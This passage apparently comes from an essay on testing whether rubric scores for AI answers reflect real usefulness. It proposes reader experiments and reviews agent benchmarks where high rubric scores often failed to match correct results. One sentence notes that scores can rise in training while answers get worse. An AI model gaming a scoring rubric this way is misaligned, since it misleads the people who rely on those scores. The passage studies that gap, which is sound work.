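People want complete answers so that they can act on them. The most direct test is therefore to randomly assign readers a high-scoring or low-scoring answer and record what they do. For a question about burns, readers could describe what they would do in a scenario. For a merger, lawyers could read a report on a contract and decide which terms to renegotiate. The answers should be about the same length, because otherwise a difference in what readers do might come from the extra reading.

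Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for a key-point rubric. There is evidence that scores can rise in training while answers get worse, but it comes from judges of the answers, not from people who used them.

Two benchmarks for AI agents come closest, because their tasks have an end result that a program can check. In *scBench-Long* (2026), agents analysed data from individual cells, and model judges also scored their work against rubrics. Of 1,068 runs, 106 reached the correct result. Among the top tenth by rubric score, 47 runs were correct (about 44%), compared with 6% of the rest. A very high score therefore helped predict success, but more than half of the top-scoring runs still failed.

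*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) found a correlation of 0.34 between rubric score and success among attempts at the same task. It warns against reading small or moderate score differences as differences in scientific quality. Both benchmarks used rubrics to score how an agent worked rather than how much its answer covered, and neither involved a reader.

People's preferences are easier to collect. In *ProactBench* (2026), eight online workers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary answers with answers it wrote guided by a rubric, and preferred the guided ones about 80% of the time. But a reader can prefer an answer that doesn't change their decision, or that makes it worse.

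In an experiment on decisions, a single average could hide that a nurse and a frightened parent need different things from an answer. Comparing two whole answers also wouldn't show which point had helped, so some readers should get versions that differ by one sentence, such as the one about rings. The experimenters would have to count harmful actions as well as useful ones, because someone who takes off their rings after reading answer B may also reach for a needle.
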